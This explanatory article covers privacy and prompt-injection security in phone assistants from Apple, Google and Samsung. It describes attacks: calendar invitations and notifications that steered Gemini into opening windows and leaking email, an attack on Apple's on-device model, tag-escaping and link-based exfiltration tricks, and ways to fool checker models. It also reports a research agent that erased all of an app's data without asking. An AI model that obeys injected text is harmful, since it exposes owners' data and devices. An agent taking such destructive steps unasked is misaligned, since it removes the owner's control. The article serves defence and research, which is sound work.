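Apple now runs part of Private Cloud Compute on Google's cloud, so machines in Google's data centers handle some iPhone owners' requests. The engineers said that each piece of hardware there must supply two attestations from separate vendors. An attacker would have to forge both.

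Scientific American wrote in June that the security of this arrangement depended largely on Apple's word until the company opened it to outside inspection. In the same week, the engineers said that researchers could run every Private Cloud Compute application in their test environment. These statements are compatible because running the software does not show a researcher who has physical access to the machines in Google's buildings. Florian Schaub, who studies privacy at the University of Michigan, told the magazine that most consumers lack the expertise to inspect code, but that openness lets others check Apple's claims for them.

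Apple pays about $1 billion a year for the Gemini technology behind Siri's largest model, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Scientific American. Apple runs that model inside Private Cloud Compute, so Siri requests don't go to the Gemini app's servers, and Google's rules on chat history don't apply to them.

When an iPhone app uses a Google or Anthropic model directly, the data goes to that company. Apple gives developers a common way to connect to such models, but it doesn't control the other company's software and can't prove what that software does, so its engineers said the guarantees stop there. They told developers to read the other company's terms and explain them to users.

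Two budgeting apps could have identical chat boxes, one answering through Private Cloud Compute and the other through an outside model, and an owner may not notice the difference. The privacy labels in Apple's App Store should help, since developers have to declare what their app collects, including anything it sends to another company. But developers fill in the labels themselves, and the engineers said it was up to developers to find out what the other company does with the data.

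iPhone owners do have one log. Since 2024 they have been able to export an Apple Intelligence Report, a list of the requests their phone has sent to Private Cloud Compute. It covers what left the phone, not what Siri did inside other companies' apps.

### Samsung's on-device switch and its personal data store

On a Galaxy phone, Google's rules apply to Gemini, and Samsung's apply to Bixby and Galaxy AI, Samsung's collection of AI features. Since the Galaxy S24, the Galaxy AI settings have included a switch that makes the phone process data only on the device. Turning it on disables features that need a server, such as some photo editing, but others, such as phone call translation, still work.

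The switch is blunt, but an owner can understand it without knowing anything about attestations. A researcher can also partly test it from outside by turning it on, using the features and watching whether the phone sends anything to Samsung's servers. Its weak point is scope, because Samsung introduced the switch two years before it rebuilt Bixby, and it is unclear whether the switch covers what people say to the new version.

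With the Galaxy S25, Samsung added the Personal Data Engine, which learns from how the owner uses the phone and supplies information to features such as Now Brief, a daily summary. Samsung says that this information stays on the phone and that Knox Vault, which is separate security hardware, helps protect it. This is good protection against a thief who takes the phone apart, but it does not limit the Samsung features that have permission to read the information. A summary of someone's habits can also reveal more than any single app does. Owners can limit this access mainly by switching features off. BGR noted that they could turn off Galaxy AI features such as Call Screening and Now Nudge separately or all together.

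### What outsiders can check

| Claim | What an outsider can check | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apple: Private Cloud Compute keeps no data | The published software, and whether an iPhone rejects a server running anything else | The hardware behind the attestations, including machines in Google's buildings |
| Google: nobody at the company can see into Private AI Compute | The published parts and the auditor's findings | Google's continued decision not to change the system |
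| Google: reviewers see chats detached from the owner's account | Nothing | All of it, including deletion after three years |
| Samsung: with the switch on, Galaxy AI works only on the phone | The phone's network traffic | Which features the switch covers |

Disconnecting a chat from a user's account protects privacy less for a screenshot than for a typed question, because a screenshot of something like a food order can show the customer's name and address wherever Google stores it.

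### One message in a work chat

Google's list includes Slack, a workplace chat app, but Gemini may not yet be able to carry out a request such as telling a colleague there that a meeting has moved. Outlook is also on the list, but when asked to write an email there, Gemini only produced a link for composing one, according to TecnoAndroid. The messaging apps LINE and KakaoTalk appear among the test entries, so Google seems to be preparing Gemini for this kind of request.

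Gemini would open Slack on the virtual phone and take a screenshot to find Dana. The screenshot might show a list of recent conversations, including a manager's line about redundancies and a colleague's about a medical appointment. Dana's conversation might include her home address, sent last week. The task needed only one name and one sentence, but Gemini would have captured messages from half a dozen people without their consent.

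The limits described so far would all work as designed, but they wouldn't help. Gemini stayed within Slack, which the owner had allowed it to use. With "Ask every time," Gemini would ask for permission before the owner knew what was on the screen. If the owner turned off Keep Activity, the reviewers who help improve Google's services wouldn't see the screenshots, but Gemini would still take them. The promised activity history would show that Gemini had used Slack, but not how many messages it had seen.

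An app action would avoid the problem. If Slack declared a function for sending a message, Gemini could fill in the recipient and the text without looking at any conversation. Gemini's connection to WhatsApp is nearly as narrow, since it uses contacts and message logs to find the right person but does not read the chats. Siri AI can search far more of the owner's messages, but it does not need to send Google a picture of the whole inbox to do so.

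Google could also hide the parts of the screen that a task doesn't need. Android already does something similar: Engadget reports that phones with Android 15 or later will mask passwords and banking details on web pages by default during screen sharing. Masking a chat list is harder, because the phone has to read the names itself to know which row is Dana's. A small model on the phone might be able to do this before any picture went to the cloud, but Google has not announced such a feature. For now, an owner who wants to keep Gemini out of a messaging app can refuse when Android first asks whether Gemini may work there, and send the message by hand.

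## How incoming messages and other outside content can steer an assistant

An assistant that opens a chat to find a name also reads what other people have written there, and their words can change what it does next. This is called indirect prompt injection, and the instructions can be hidden in a message, an invitation or a web page. Apple's engineers told developers in June 2026 that solving this was still an active area of research, and that the best approach for now was to assess an app's risk and then reduce it.

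### Why a model can mistake a stranger's text for a command

Suppose the owner asks, "What's on my calendar this week?" An ordinary calendar app fetches the events and displays them. It only shows an event's title, whatever someone has typed there, because it has no code for carrying out instructions in a title.

An assistant built on a language model handles the question differently. Its software first assembles one long text, which typically contains:

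- the maker's standing instructions on how the assistant should behave;
- descriptions of the functions the model can call, such as deleting an event or turning on a light;
- the owner's question;
- the events themselves, including titles and notes that other people wrote.

The model processes all of this as one sequence and generates either an answer or a call to one of the functions. Labels in the sequence can show where the owner's question ends and the calendar data begins, and makers train their models to give the owner's words more weight. But the model learns to follow the labels through examples, and no code forces it to, so if an event's title reads like a request, the model may treat it as one. This applies to any assistant built on a language model, including Bixby since March 2026.

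Training the model to ignore every request in outside text would make it much less useful. An owner may want the assistant to do what their mother asks in an email, or to set a reminder because an invitation says to bring a passport. So the model has to judge which requests the owner would want it to act on, and an attacker tries to write a request that the model will mistake for one of these.

The software may add outside text to the owner's request at the start, as with the calendar, or a function may return it during a task. For example, Gemini reads product descriptions while carrying out a shopping task.

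Apple generally advises developers to treat any outside input as a possible route for an attack. The Loose Leaf app has a feature that plans tea parties using past orders, saved recipes, the calendar and a feed of friends' posts. The engineers marked the calendar and the feed as untrusted, because anyone can send an invitation and anyone listed as a friend can post. They did not mark the saved recipes, even though friends can send each other recipes through the app and a saved one could contain someone else's text. Text also moves around inside a phone, as the poisoned timer label showed, so a fixed list of untrusted sources will miss some untrusted text.

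### Changing the details or choosing the action

Apple's engineers distinguish two effects of an injection. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the details of an action the owner wanted, as with the redirected message to the owner's mother. In action poisoning, the attacker influences which action the assistant takes. For example, the owner asks for a summary of an email, and the assistant opens a web page whose address includes the email's text.

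Opening a web page can disclose private information because the browser sends the page's address to the site's server. If the address contains the text of an email, whoever runs the site receives that text. An assistant that asked before every message and payment would still allow this unless it also treated opening a link as a possible disclosure.

Action poisoning should be easier to catch with a confirmation than data poisoning. Someone who asked for a summary wouldn't expect a question about opening a website, but with data poisoning the owner expects a prompt and is more likely to miss a wrong name in it.

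An attacker can also do harm by changing what the assistant tells the owner, even if the assistant takes no action. If Siri falsely reported that a meeting had moved to a different café, the owner would go there. Apple's two terms don't cover this case.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, calls the most dangerous setup a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Apple's engineers used the term in their talk and extended the third element to any action with side effects.

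The extension makes sense because an attacker who only wants to delete photos doesn't need a way to get data out. It also makes private data less essential than the engineers' list suggests, because an attacker could still get an assistant with no access to such data to unlock the owner's front door.

Phone assistants can usually read private data, take in content from strangers and send information out. Siri AI can search the owner's mail and messages, strangers can write to both, and Siri can send messages. The owner can limit this combination but loses some convenience. BGR's *You Can Now Choose Which Apps Siri AI Can Access* describes an Excluded Apps list that arrived with iOS 27.2 in October. Adding a mail app to the list removes both a source of private data and a channel that strangers can write to. According to BGR, it may also stop Siri from drafting emails there.

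Willison had raised this problem before Apple released its more personal Siri. When Apple delayed the release in March 2025, he wrote in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* that he had "a hunch that this delay might relate to security". He called the planned mix of private data, tools and messages from strangers the worst possible combination for prompt injection.

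This was an outsider's guess, and Apple has not confirmed it. In interviews that June, Apple executives said the first version had not been reliable enough to release, which doesn't rule out security as part of the reason. In the 2026 talk, the engineers said that in designing Siri AI they had used some of the protections they recommended, but they did not connect this work to the delay.

### The calendar invitation that opened a window

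In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested attacks of this kind on assistants that people were already using: Gemini on the web, Gemini on phones and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. They attacked only their own accounts.

In one attack on Gemini, the attacker has some computing skills, a laptop and the victim's email address. The attacker sends the victim an email or calendar invitation, or shares a document, with instructions in its title. The attack begins when the victim asks Gemini an everyday question about their emails, events or files.

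Google Calendar has a setting that lets the owner choose whether to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only once the owner responds by email. The researchers thought most people would never change the default. A stricter setting also would not stop all the attackers they considered, who included a spouse, a boss or a former friend.

In one demonstration, text in a calendar invitation causes Gemini to open an apartment's windows after the user asks about upcoming events and thanks it for the answer. Google had designed Gemini so that the part handling the calendar could not start the part handling the home, but the invitation's text still reached the central model that directs both.

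The researchers sorted 14 scenarios into five classes:

| Class | What the outside text does | Scenarios, with the researchers' risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes what Gemini says in the current chat | Abusive speech (high), promoting an investment (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Changes what Gemini remembers for later chats | Disinformation (low) |
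| Tool misuse | Misuses the service the owner asked about | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Sets off a different service | Opening windows (critical), turning on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Opens another app on the phone | Downloading a file (medium), finding the user's location (high), streaming video of the user over Zoom (critical), leaking meetings (very high), leaking emails (critical), a worm that spreads by email (critical) |

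The last class works only on Android, because it depends on how the operating system lets Gemini open other apps.

The paper describes three of the 14 scenarios without a new demonstration. The researchers argued that an attacker who can make Gemini show a link to an investment page could make it show a phishing site, and that one who can extract email data could use that data to spread the attack to the victim's contacts. For the third scenario, disinformation, they relied on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger.

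The demonstrated data leaks were smaller than the ratings might suggest. One sent out the titles of six meetings, and the other sent out the subject line of an email. Opening a web page gave away the user's rough location through the phone's internet address. Still, an attacker who can extract one subject line can probably extract more.

### How the researchers rated the risk

The ratings come from a method that the researchers adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. They combined the worst harm a scenario could do with a likelihood score, which is the average of six marks from 0 to 3. By their description, most of the attacks would get these marks:

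- equipment: 3, because a laptop is enough;
- expertise: 2, for someone with a computing degree;
- opportunity: 3, because the attack can happen at any time;
- knowledge: 2, because the attacker needs the victim's email address;
- preparation: 3, for less than a day;
- user involvement: 2, because the victim only has to ask a common question.

The average is 2.5, and the method labels any score of 2.4 or higher "very likely". The score measures how easy an attack is to attempt. The researchers filmed their attacks but did not report how often the attacks failed, so "very likely" does not mean that a given invitation would probably work.

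They concluded that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk, but their own list puts ten of the 14 scenarios, or 71%, in that range. The published figure matches 11 out of 15, so they may have counted the Zoom scenario twice because they tested it with both an invitation and an email. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

### Google's response and the lower risk figure

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences, and the two sides met online in March. In June, Google sent a statement for the paper saying that it had:

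- introduced user confirmations broadly for sensitive operations, including risky ones that involve Workspace data, several apps or control of a device;
- improved its detection of suspicious links;
- added classifiers, programs that try to recognise malicious instructions.

In its statement, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the attacks had opened real windows. Google also said it had rerun the researchers' original prompts with many variations and confirmed that the defences held. The paper includes no independent check of Google's testing.

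The paper also estimates that a combination of five protections, including comparing what the assistant would do with and without the outside text, could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. The researchers based this on how much harder they thought an attack would become, and did not repeat the attacks. They estimated that an attacker would need PhD-level skills in AI, a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge of the safeguards and months of preparation.

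Those marks lower the average to about 1.17, and the method calls anything from 0.6 up to 1.2 "unlikely". One more point on any of the six marks would have raised the average to 1.33, or "moderately likely". All six scenarios that the researchers moved down to medium would then have been rated high.

The five protections also differ from the ones Google said it had introduced, although both sets include user confirmation. The lower figure is best read as the researchers' estimate of what a well-defended assistant could achieve, not as a measure of how safe Gemini became in 2025.

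### A way in through notifications

Google's new defences did not block every attack. *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that message notifications could also steer Gemini on Android. SafeBreach, a security company where Yair, one of the calendar researchers, worked, found the flaw. It told Google in August 2025, about two months after Google had described its strengthened defences, and Google fixed the flaw on its servers in November.

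The demonstrated effects were similar to those of the calendar attacks. Mondo's *Noćna mora na Androidu*, a report from a Bosnian news site, says that SafeBreach made Gemini open smart windows, turn on a boiler, join a Zoom video call and change the information it saves about the phone's owner. Gemini could also present a fake message as coming from a real contact, such as a spouse or boss. The owner did not have to open the attacker's message, because Gemini only had to see the notification.

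Notifications are in some ways an easier route for an attacker than calendar invitations. An attacker needs only a phone number to reach someone on WhatsApp, and no calendar setting can block the message. Gemini can't access WhatsApp histories, but a stranger's new message can still reach the model through Device assistance.

Nassi and colleagues warned in 2025 about attacks that start without any request from the owner, giving the example of Apple Intelligence, which summarises notifications as they arrive. A feature that only writes summaries can do less damage than an assistant that can act, although a false summary could still mislead its reader. Nassi and colleagues also warned that an attacker could plant instructions in a public place, such as the name of a fake restaurant on Google Maps, and wait for an assistant to read them, without needing to know whose it was.

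### RSAC's test of Apple's on-device model

In April 2026, RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference, published an attack on the small language model that runs on the iPhone and that other companies' apps can use. *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports that the attack got past both Apple's filters and the model's own guardrails, and made the model produce output the attacker had chosen. It worked on 76 of 100 random prompts. In the published example, the model insulted the user.

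RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people were already using apps vulnerable to the attack. It based this on the number of App Store reviews, assuming that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one, so the figure is very rough. RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025, and Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. RSAC had seen no sign that attackers had used the technique.

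The 76% figure measures control over the model's output, not successful thefts, so it does not mean that an attacker could take over Siri three times out of four. An attacker who controls that output can reach only the data and functions that the software around the model provides, which might include the owner's health records in a fitness app or family films in a video editor. RSAC wrote that an attacker might be able to access such data.

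Siri also has more layers between the model and the phone. An attacker who fooled Siri's model into choosing an action would still have to get past Apple's risk evaluation and, for some actions, the rule that the phone must be unlocked. RSAC tested neither of these protections, and its work predates Siri AI, which sends its harder requests to larger models on Apple's servers.

Siri also has access to far more than a fitness app does, so an attacker would gain more by exploiting it. But Siri's risk evaluation doesn't cover apps that use the on-device model directly. Their developers have to add any confirmations themselves, so a small app that summarises incoming messages could be easier to exploit than Siri, even on the same phone.

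### Agents misled by what is on the screen

Screen automation exposes an assistant to text that strangers can write inside an app, such as product descriptions, reviews and posts. In *Hijacking JARVIS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how easily such text misleads AI agents that operate Android phones. They tested seven agents from research projects, not Gemini, Siri or Bixby.

The team built AgentHazard, a tool that replaces text on the screen while an agent works. It changes only text that an outsider could normally write, because the researchers assumed an attacker could publish a post or a product listing but couldn't alter the app or the phone's system. The agents attempted 58 tasks, such as creating a playlist or sending a text, in eight apps on a simulated phone. The researchers also built single-step tests from 210 screenshots of 14 popular commercial apps. Together, the two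 sets of tests covered more than 3,000 attack scenarios.

The misleading text tried to make the agent tap something, leave the screen or stop the task early. The agents followed bare instructions in 9.8% of cases on average. The rate rose to 24.8% when the text mentioned the agent's task, and to 28.8% when people wrote it by hand for the situation. An attacker can automatically produce text that mentions the task, because most apps offer a small number of common functions.

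Stopping the task was the easiest effect to achieve. With handwritten text, agents stopped early in 43.1% of cases, often after text that looked like a system message. An abandoned dinner order would be a nuisance, but it would matter more if the assistant falsely reported that it had sent an urgent message.

The models were easier to mislead when they also saw a picture of the screen. In the single-step tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the misleading text 29% of the time when it received only a written description of the screen, and 44% when it also received the picture. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates were 16% and 23%. This matters for Gemini, which works from pictures of the screen.

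The researchers trained a small model on ordinary phone tasks. It got better at the tasks, but misleading text fooled it 46% of the time, up from 28%. Including attacks in the training lowered the rate to 33%, which was still higher than before any training.

These rates can't predict how often Gemini would go wrong. The agents finished only about a quarter of their tasks on average even without interference, and AI companies have since replaced the models they used with much stronger ones. Google has also put restrictions around Gemini that these agents lacked. The study more reliably shows the kind of failure to expect, and one of its cases is especially relevant to confirmation.

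An agent tasked with deleting a single recipe from a recipe app saw a false on-screen notice that the task was impossible. It concluded that the app was broken and tried to repair it. It opened the phone's settings and, without asking first, erased all of the app's data, including every recipe the user had saved.

The agent itself added the step of erasing the data, after treating a false statement in the notice as true. Because the notice did not tell it to erase anything, a filter that looked only for commands might have found nothing suspicious. Liu and colleagues recommended requiring confirmation before destructive steps, which would have given the user a chance to stop the erasure. Gemini's restriction to the apps a task needs should also prevent a detour into the phone's settings, if the restriction holds.

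### Attacks on real users

All the attacks described here were tests by researchers. RSAC had not seen attackers use its technique, and Mondo reported no evidence that anyone had used the notification flaw against real users, but each statement covers only one flaw.

According to Clubic's *iOS 27.2 corrige 163 failles, dont certaines touchent Apple Intelligence*, Apple's October update fixed a more recent flaw that could let a remote attacker reach sensitive data on iPhones that support Apple Intelligence. This flaw is harder to classify because Apple did not say which data was at risk or how an attack would work. The fix added permission checks, which suggests an ordinary access fault more than a model steered by outside content. Apple knew of no attacks using any of the flaws fixed in that update.

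Real attacks could also be hard to recognise. An owner who finds a meeting missing from the calendar might assume they deleted it or that the assistant misheard them. Neither the iPhone's exportable report nor Android's promised activity history is meant to show which message or invitation led the assistant to act. The owner would have to find the suspicious text themselves, and it may be in an invitation they never opened.

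## Technical limits on what injected instructions can do

A phone's owner may never see the text that misled the assistant, so phone makers need protections that work without the owner's help. Apple and Google both combine several protections because no single one covers every case.

### Why Apple puts fixed rules first

Apple's engineers put deterministic protections before probabilistic ones because fixed rules are easier to audit. A developer can read a rule such as "never place an order without asking" and work out what it will do, whatever text an attacker injects. A developer can only test a filter for malicious text on examples, and an attacker can keep rewording. If a filter had an independent 99% chance of stopping each attempt, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

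The engineers still recommended probabilistic measures, partly because models are improving quickly. In a question-and-answer session, also in June, an Apple engineer said that Siri AI combines deterministic measures, such as confirmation prompts, with probabilistic ones, such as spotlighting, which marks untrusted text for the model. The confirmation prompts may be only partly deterministic, since Apple has not said whether fixed rules decide when Siri asks.

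### Removing data and marking text

Apple showed both measures in its Foundation Models framework, a toolkit for building an assistant into an app. Before the model reads the conversation, the framework runs code written by the developer that can change what the model receives. The code runs when the owner makes a request and again at every later step of the task.

The code can redact sensitive data by replacing it with a placeholder, as Loose Leaf, the invented tea app, could do with personal details in past orders. An attacker can't make the model leak something it never received, but the code has to recognise what is sensitive. That is easier for a card number, which has a fixed format, than for a note such as "the spare key is under the blue pot". The task may also need the data, since an assistant can't have tea delivered without an address. A developer could avoid this problem by giving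 the model a stand-in such as "home address" and having ordinary code fill in the real one. Redaction doesn't stop injected instructions that need no sensitive data, such as an instruction to delete photos.

Spotlighting puts tags around text from strangers so that the model can tell it apart from the owner's request. In Apple's example, tags containing the word "untrusted" surround each post from Loose Leaf's public feed. The code always adds the tags, but the model can ignore them, and the engineers warned that an attacker could write an injection that cancels them out. For example, a post could contain a copy of the closing tag, so that the rest of the post seemed to be outside the tags. A developer could block that trick by stripping such tags from posts first, but a persuasive instruction inside the tags might still work.

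Spotlighting also helps only where the developer applies it. The poisoned timer label comes back from the phone's own list of timers, which few developers would think to mark. The marking lasts for only one pass through the model, so the code has to mark a post again at each step.

### Filtering text and links

Content classifiers, which look for malicious instructions, can stop known attacks without interrupting the owner. Google uses them in Gemini, but Apple's engineers did not mention them among the measures they described.

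*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared how well eight models and settings classified a public set of safe and unsafe prompts. They missed between 11% and 34% of the unsafe ones, although at least 90% of the prompts they flagged were unsafe. The set was fixed in advance, and an attacker who could try different wordings against a known classifier would probably get more past it. A filter that looks for commands can also let through a harmful false statement, such as the notice that led a research agent to erase a user's recipes.

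Links need separate treatment because a web address can carry private text out of the phone, as in Apple's example of the email summary. Ordinary code could prevent this by refusing any address the model composed. If the code still accepted links copied unchanged from an email, an attacker could include two and learn whether the owner is away next week by telling the model to open one if so and the other if not. Limiting the assistant to a list of trusted sites would stop that, unless one of those sites forwards visitors elsewhere. Google has said only that it improved its detection of suspicious links, and Apple's engineers did not present a rule for links.

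### A checkpoint before every function call

Apple's framework also lets developers run their own code after the model chooses a function but before that function runs. If the code produces an error, the framework doesn't call the function. Apple guarantees that the code runs before every call, so an injection can't skip it.

Apple's sample code requires the owner's confirmation before it calls the function that orders tea, and lets every other function through. Loose Leaf's assistant can also post to a public feed, which the engineers had identified as a way to leak private information, and the sample would allow this without confirmation. Although the check runs on every call, it stops only the functions the developer thought of. A safer default would be to list the harmless functions and stop everything else.

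A checkpoint that looks only at the function's name can still let a wrong detail through. It also can't stop the model from giving the owner a false answer, because the model needs no function to do that. Developers could write stricter rules that depend on what the model has read, such as blocking public posting for the rest of a conversation once it contains a stranger's post. That would prevent leaks through public posts whatever the stranger's post said, but the assistant could no longer read friends' posts and then announce a tea party.

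### Google's layers in Gemini and Android

Google has described a similar mixture for Gemini, which combines confirmations with classifiers and link detection. It can also fix flaws on its own servers, as it did after the notification attack. Such fixes can protect every phone at once, but outsiders have little to inspect.

In May 2026, Google added that Gemini starts a screen automation task only when the owner tells it to. If ordinary code enforces this, a calendar invitation can't start an order by itself, though text inside a shopping app could still change an order the owner had requested. While a task runs, Android also shows a notification that Gemini is working, which the owner can't dismiss. The notification doesn't show whose text has influenced Gemini.

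On users' phones, Gemini can already act only in apps on Google's permitted list, and Android shows a dialog the first time it works in each one. Both limits can stop an injected instruction from sending Gemini into a new app, but they don't help if the attack stays within an app the owner has approved, such as a shopping app with a stored card.

Google also said in its May post that it was building new safeguards into Android to protect against prompt injection when Gemini acts on the owner's behalf. It compared them with the protections in Chrome's auto browse feature, in which Gemini operates websites. Google did not name the safeguards or say what they do, whether they are fixed rules or models, or when they would arrive, so it is hard to tell whether an update contains them.

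### Checking each step with a second model

Fixed rules are hard to apply to screen automation because a tap may have no label. Researchers have therefore built checkers that look at the screen and the agent's proposed step before the agent takes it. The four described here are research systems, and their developers did not test them on Siri AI, Bixby or Gemini's screen automation.

*OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines fixed rules with a model. The rules detect changes to the phone's file records and search the screen for sensitive terms and patterns such as card numbers. The model looks for harm that depends on context, such as an offensive message. In the main experiments, the system raised an alarm if either part did.

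For SeerGuard, Yu and colleagues trained a model to describe in words what would happen after a tap and to judge whether that outcome was safe. SeerGuard also screens the owner's request at the start, and an alarm at either stage ends the task.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set a tolerated rate of harm. One model gives each proposed step a risk score between 0 and 1. Software then uses steps already labelled as harmful or harmless to find the highest score it can let through. It adds one to the number of harmful steps let through and one to the total number of labelled steps, and the first figure divided by the second must not exceed the user's limit. With 1,075 labelled steps and a 5% limit, the threshold may let through at most 52 harmful ones. Steps that score above the threshold go to a second model, which recommends stopping, asking the owner or having the agent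 reconsider.

The limit is an average over steps. An owner who chose 1% could still see ten harmful steps in every 1,000 the agent proposed. The guarantee also holds only if future steps resemble the labelled ones, and an attacker can undermine that condition by designing an unfamiliar screen. Feng and colleagues suggest adjusting the calculation for differences such as new apps, but that requires knowing how the mix of steps has changed.

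*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) presents a checker small enough to run on the phone, so no screenshot has to leave the device for checking. The checker can look back only three steps, so it keeps a written record of what the owner authorised. In one example, an agent has to send money to a number found in a WhatsApp chat. It reads the number at step 2 but selects a different recipient at step 6. By then the checker can no longer see the chat, but its record still holds the number. The checker may block the transfer as early as step 6 and must block it by step 9, when the agent would confirm the payment.

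| System and test set | Comparison: harmful / harmless cases stopped | With the system: harmful / harmless cases stopped | Delay per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Sentinel: MobileRisk, 102 harmful and 102 harmless runs | Same model without the rules: 64% / 27% | 81% / 53% | 0.07 seconds, according to its developers |
| SeerGuard: MobileSafetyBench, 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks | Agent alone: 13% / 0% | 66% / 17% | About 1.7 seconds |
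| CORA: MobileRisk | AutoGLM, an agent without CORA: 44% / 26% | 76% / 54% | None in the main results |
| MobileGrail: MobileVeto, 210 harmful runs, each with a harmless counterpart | Same model before training: 65% / 76% | 76% / 16% | 4.7 seconds for a compressed version |

The OS-Sentinel percentages come from a retest by Yu and colleagues, and the harmless share follows from their published accuracy figures. The SeerGuard percentages follow from their weighted scores, which combine safety and usefulness.

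### Reading the results

Readers cannot rank the systems by these scores, because the test sets define harm differently. Zhang and colleagues point out that MobileRisk marks some steps as unsafe when the agent is only searching or browsing. Their own test set, MobileVeto, counts a step as harmful only if the simulated app's records show the damage. When they ran OS-Sentinel on MobileVeto, using a different model, it stopped 39% of harmful steps and interrupted 57% of harmless runs.

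The choice of harmless test cases matters as much. Half of MobileRisk's harmless runs are corrected copies of harmful ones, so a checker that reacts to warning signs will often stop them. CORA's second model had to step in at only 0.42% of steps on 150 ordinary tasks that Feng and colleagues wrote.

Sun and colleagues accept more false alarms because a false alarm only causes a pause, while a missed danger can do irreversible harm. That is a good reason for an occasional pause, but stopping half of all harmless tasks would encourage approval fatigue. SeerGuard's false alarms are more disruptive because it abandons the task. With an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, SeerGuard raised the share of high-risk tasks refused from 49% to 79%, but the share of low-risk tasks completed fell from 93% to 69%. The training data may be partly responsible. In one example, the owner asks the agent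 to buy a white T-shirt, and the tap on the checkout button is labeled unsafe.

CORA did not clearly reduce harm in its developers' own test. On 150 harmful tasks, the agent carried out harmful steps 4.4% of the time with CORA and 3.6% without it. With CORA, it also carried out far more steps overall, 80% compared with 44%. Feng and colleagues call the overall figure the "Goal Achievement Rate", although it counts steps carried out rather than tasks finished. These results better support the claim that CORA allows more independence at a similar level of harm than the claim that it makes the agent safer.

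The delays are uncertain too. Sun and colleagues' figure of 66 milliseconds is hard to reconcile with the 5 and 25 seconds that Zhang and colleagues typically measured for two large cloud models used as checkers. Yu and colleagues timed SeerGuard on only six tasks. The compressed MobileGrail stopped 71% of harmful steps, slightly fewer than the version in the table, and would add more than two minutes to a 30-step task. A cloud model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, stopped 95.5% of harmful steps on MobileVeto and interrupted 7.6% of harmless runs. But it also produced the answers used to train MobileGrail, and it must be sent a copy of every screen.

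Zhang and colleagues also tested MobileGrail as a guard for a working agent on 110 tasks containing attacks. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3, partly successful ones rose from 12 to 18, and completed tasks rose from 48 to 58. An unguarded agent using OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna allowed 2 fully successful attacks and completed 67 tasks, so a better agent may help as much as a checker.

### Fooling the checker

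Apart from OS-Sentinel's fixed rules, these checkers are models that read untrusted text, so a message that misleads the agent could also mislead the checker.

CORA, the system from Feng and colleagues, freezes the owner's request at the start and treats everything on the screen as evidence, never as instructions. Without this feature, CORA needed a much stricter threshold to stay within the limit on harm. Code can keep the request from changing, but the model still has to treat the screen text as evidence, much as it has to follow the tags in spotlighting.

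MobileGrail writes on-screen instructions into a separate part of its record to keep them apart from what the owner authorised. Zhang and colleagues tested the record on 35 pairs of identical actions, in which the owner had authorised only one of each pair. The checker judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs with the full record, and in 7 without the part about authorisation. But the same model writes the record, and it may use what it reads in an app to fill in details the owner left open. If a stranger's message reading "this is my new number" convinced the model, the wrong number could enter the record as authorised and influence every later step.

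Injected text cannot change OS-Sentinel's rules, which still run if an attacker fools its model. On their own, the rules classified only about 55% of MobileRisk runs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They can detect a changed system file but not a message sent to the wrong contact.

Yu and colleagues give an example, not a structural defence, in which a post in a photo app told the agent to buy 100 NVIDIA shares. The original model judged it safe to open the trading app, while their trained version stopped the agent. An attacker who knew about the checker could keep rewriting the post until both models accepted it. In MobileGrail's tests, software refined the attacks using the agents' responses, not the checker's, so the checker might stop fewer attacks aimed at it directly.

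A checker would be harder to mislead if its only inputs were the owner's request and a description of the step generated by ordinary code. This is feasible for an app action, which already has a name and labelled details. But describing a tap on an unlabelled button requires reading the screen, and the attacker may have written part of what it shows.

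## Whether people check what they approve

A confirmation prompt works only if the phone's owner reads it and can tell from it whether the action is bad. If either condition fails, the owner can still approve a bad action, and the maker can still point to that approval. Researchers have tested both conditions, but mostly with people supervising AI agents on a computer. Many were programmers, whose coding agents ask before running a command or changing a file. None of the studies observed phone owners answering Siri, Gemini or Bixby, so their figures don't measure how often phone owners check what they approve.

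### Reading the prompt

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, asked 16 people about their habits before testing a new kind of permission prompt on them. Only 3 reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Using "Always Allow" this way can do more damage than carelessly approving one request, because the permission also covers later requests.

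Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. Interviewees blamed the number of requests, how similar they were and pressure to deliver. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

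Approval fatigue is the tendency to accept prompts unread after seeing many of them. It doesn't require laziness. When nearly every request is harmless, reading almost never changes the answer, so people learn to stop reading. If a phone owner answered five prompts a day and one in 1,000 was bad, a bad one would appear about every 200 days, after a long run of harmless ones.

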